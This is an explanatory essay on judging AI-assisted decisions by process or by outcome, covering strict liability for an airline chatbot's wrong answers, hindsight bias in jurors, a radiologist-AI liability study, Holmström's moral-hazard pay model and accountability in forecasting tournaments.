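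Suppose an airline's chatbot gives ten wrong answers a year, each costing a passenger $650, and preventing them would cost $10,000 a year. The errors do only $6,500 of harm, so an economist would say the airline is right not to prevent them. If a court judges negligence the same way, the passengers bear the loss. Under strict liability, the airline pays them $6,500 but still has no reason to change the chatbot. The airline makes the same decision in both cases, so having to pay doesn't show that the decision was bad.

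The rule can still change the airline's behaviour. If the chatbot saves the airline only $5,000 a year, it does more harm than good. The airline will still keep it if it is liable only for negligence, but will withdraw it if it has to pay for every wrong answer. As the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980, strict liability affects how much of an activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it.

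Under strict liability, the tribunal could have awarded Moffatt the same money without deciding whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A finding of negligence is also a criticism of the airline, which might fairly object if it had tested the chatbot well. Someone can think the airline should pay for its chatbot's mistakes without thinking it trusted the chatbot too much.

### How jurors judge

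Judges can write a rule about process alone, but jurors may not be able to follow it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants to decide whether a city needed to protect a riverside property from flooding. Some took part in an imagined hearing before any flood, and others in an imagined trial after one. Kamin and Rachlinski told both groups that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood was above 10%.

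About 24% of people at the hearing thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of people at the trial found the city negligent for not having taken it. People at the trial also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been, which is hindsight bias. Most of them would have found the city negligent for doing what most people at the hearing recommended.

Kamin and Rachlinski also told some of the participants at the trial to consider other ways things might have turned out, but this made no significant difference. The participants had a clear threshold but no agreed figure for the chance of a flood, so they had to estimate it themselves after learning that one had occurred.

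*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI advice changes such judgements. The researchers asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. In some versions the radiologist had no AI. In others, an AI had also missed the problem, or had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

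In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. The radiologist therefore got little protection when the AI had also missed the bleed, but was considerably worse off when the AI had flagged it.

The radiologist saw the AI's warning before deciding, so a juror may sensibly count it against the decision, and doing so isn't necessarily outcome bias. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues gave some participants the relevant error rates, which made them less likely to side with the patient. Kneer and Skoczeń had found something similar when an expert stated the risk before people learned the outcome.

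Even a high rate of false alarms may not excuse the radiologist. If half of an AI's warnings about brain bleeds are false, a warning still means a 50% chance of a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. If the radiologist did look again and saw good evidence that this warning was false, overriding it may have been right. A juror would need to know how often radiologists are right when they disagree with the AI, which cannot be determined from the AI's error rate alone.

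Doctors who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to follow every warning. If most warnings of a bleed are false, patients will undergo unnecessary tests, but they are unlikely to sue over them. Judging decisions by their results can therefore make later decisions worse, even if each jury thinks it is enforcing care.

### Why an employer may still pay for results

An employer may have a good reason to reward or punish results even while knowing that luck affected them. Suppose an employee has to check an AI's reports, and would give up 2 to avoid the effort of checking one. A report is right 99% of the time if the employee checks it and 90% otherwise. The employer can see whether the report was right, but not whether the employee checked it.

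If the employer pays a bonus B for each right report, the employee will do better by checking when

0.99B − 2 > 0.90B

which requires a bonus above about 22.2. With a bonus of 23, the employee checks every report and still loses the bonus once in 100 reports. The employer has no grounds for thinking that the employee was careless that time. But if the employer paid the bonus anyway whenever an error might have been bad luck, the employee could skip every check and be paid just the same.

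The economist Bengt Holmström set out the general theory in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An employer who is indifferent to risk, and who cannot observe an employee's effort, should set pay so that

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the pay after result x, and u′ is how much the employee values a little more money. The probability of result x when the employee makes effort a is f(x, a), and f_a is how much that probability changes when effort increases slightly. Both λ and μ are positive constants. Pay should be higher after results that extra effort would make more likely, and lower after results it would make less likely.

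If effort has no effect on a result, f_a is zero and pay should not depend on the result. Nobody should cut a physician's pay because a patient died by chance in an operation that hospital staff performed correctly. Pay also need not depend on results if the employer can observe effort perfectly. An employer with a log of which reports the employee checked should reward checking.

Holmström also showed that any evidence of effort is valuable if the employer can learn something from it that the result doesn't show, so even an incomplete log is worth using. Employees who dislike risk will demand higher average pay when they are paid for results, because results depend partly on luck they can't control. The better the employer can observe the process, the less of that risk the employee has to bear.

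Courts face the same difficulty with lawyers. They can't watch lawyers check citations, so in practice they penalise the ones whose unchecked citations turn out to be false. A lawyer who never checks goes unnoticed if the tool happens to make no mistakes. The penalties still give every lawyer a reason to check, but they are a poor guide to which lawyers are careless.

### Holding forecasters to account

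Earlier research mostly suggested that people do better when judged by their methods rather than their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for thinking in the right way, for getting the right answers, for both, or for neither.

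Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for method, and the difference grew over time. A recommended method may stop working when the world changes, and a forecaster judged by results has a reason to abandon it.

Being accountable for method led forecasters to share their knowledge more effectively, which helped their readers. Being accountable for both method and results made forecasters more accurate than being accountable for method alone, and better at sharing knowledge than being accountable for results alone.

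The tournament gave each person many questions over many months, so these results don't justify judging a forecaster by one event. An airline could likewise judge its chatbot team by the accuracy of 10,000 answers, only one of which would be the answer Moffatt received.
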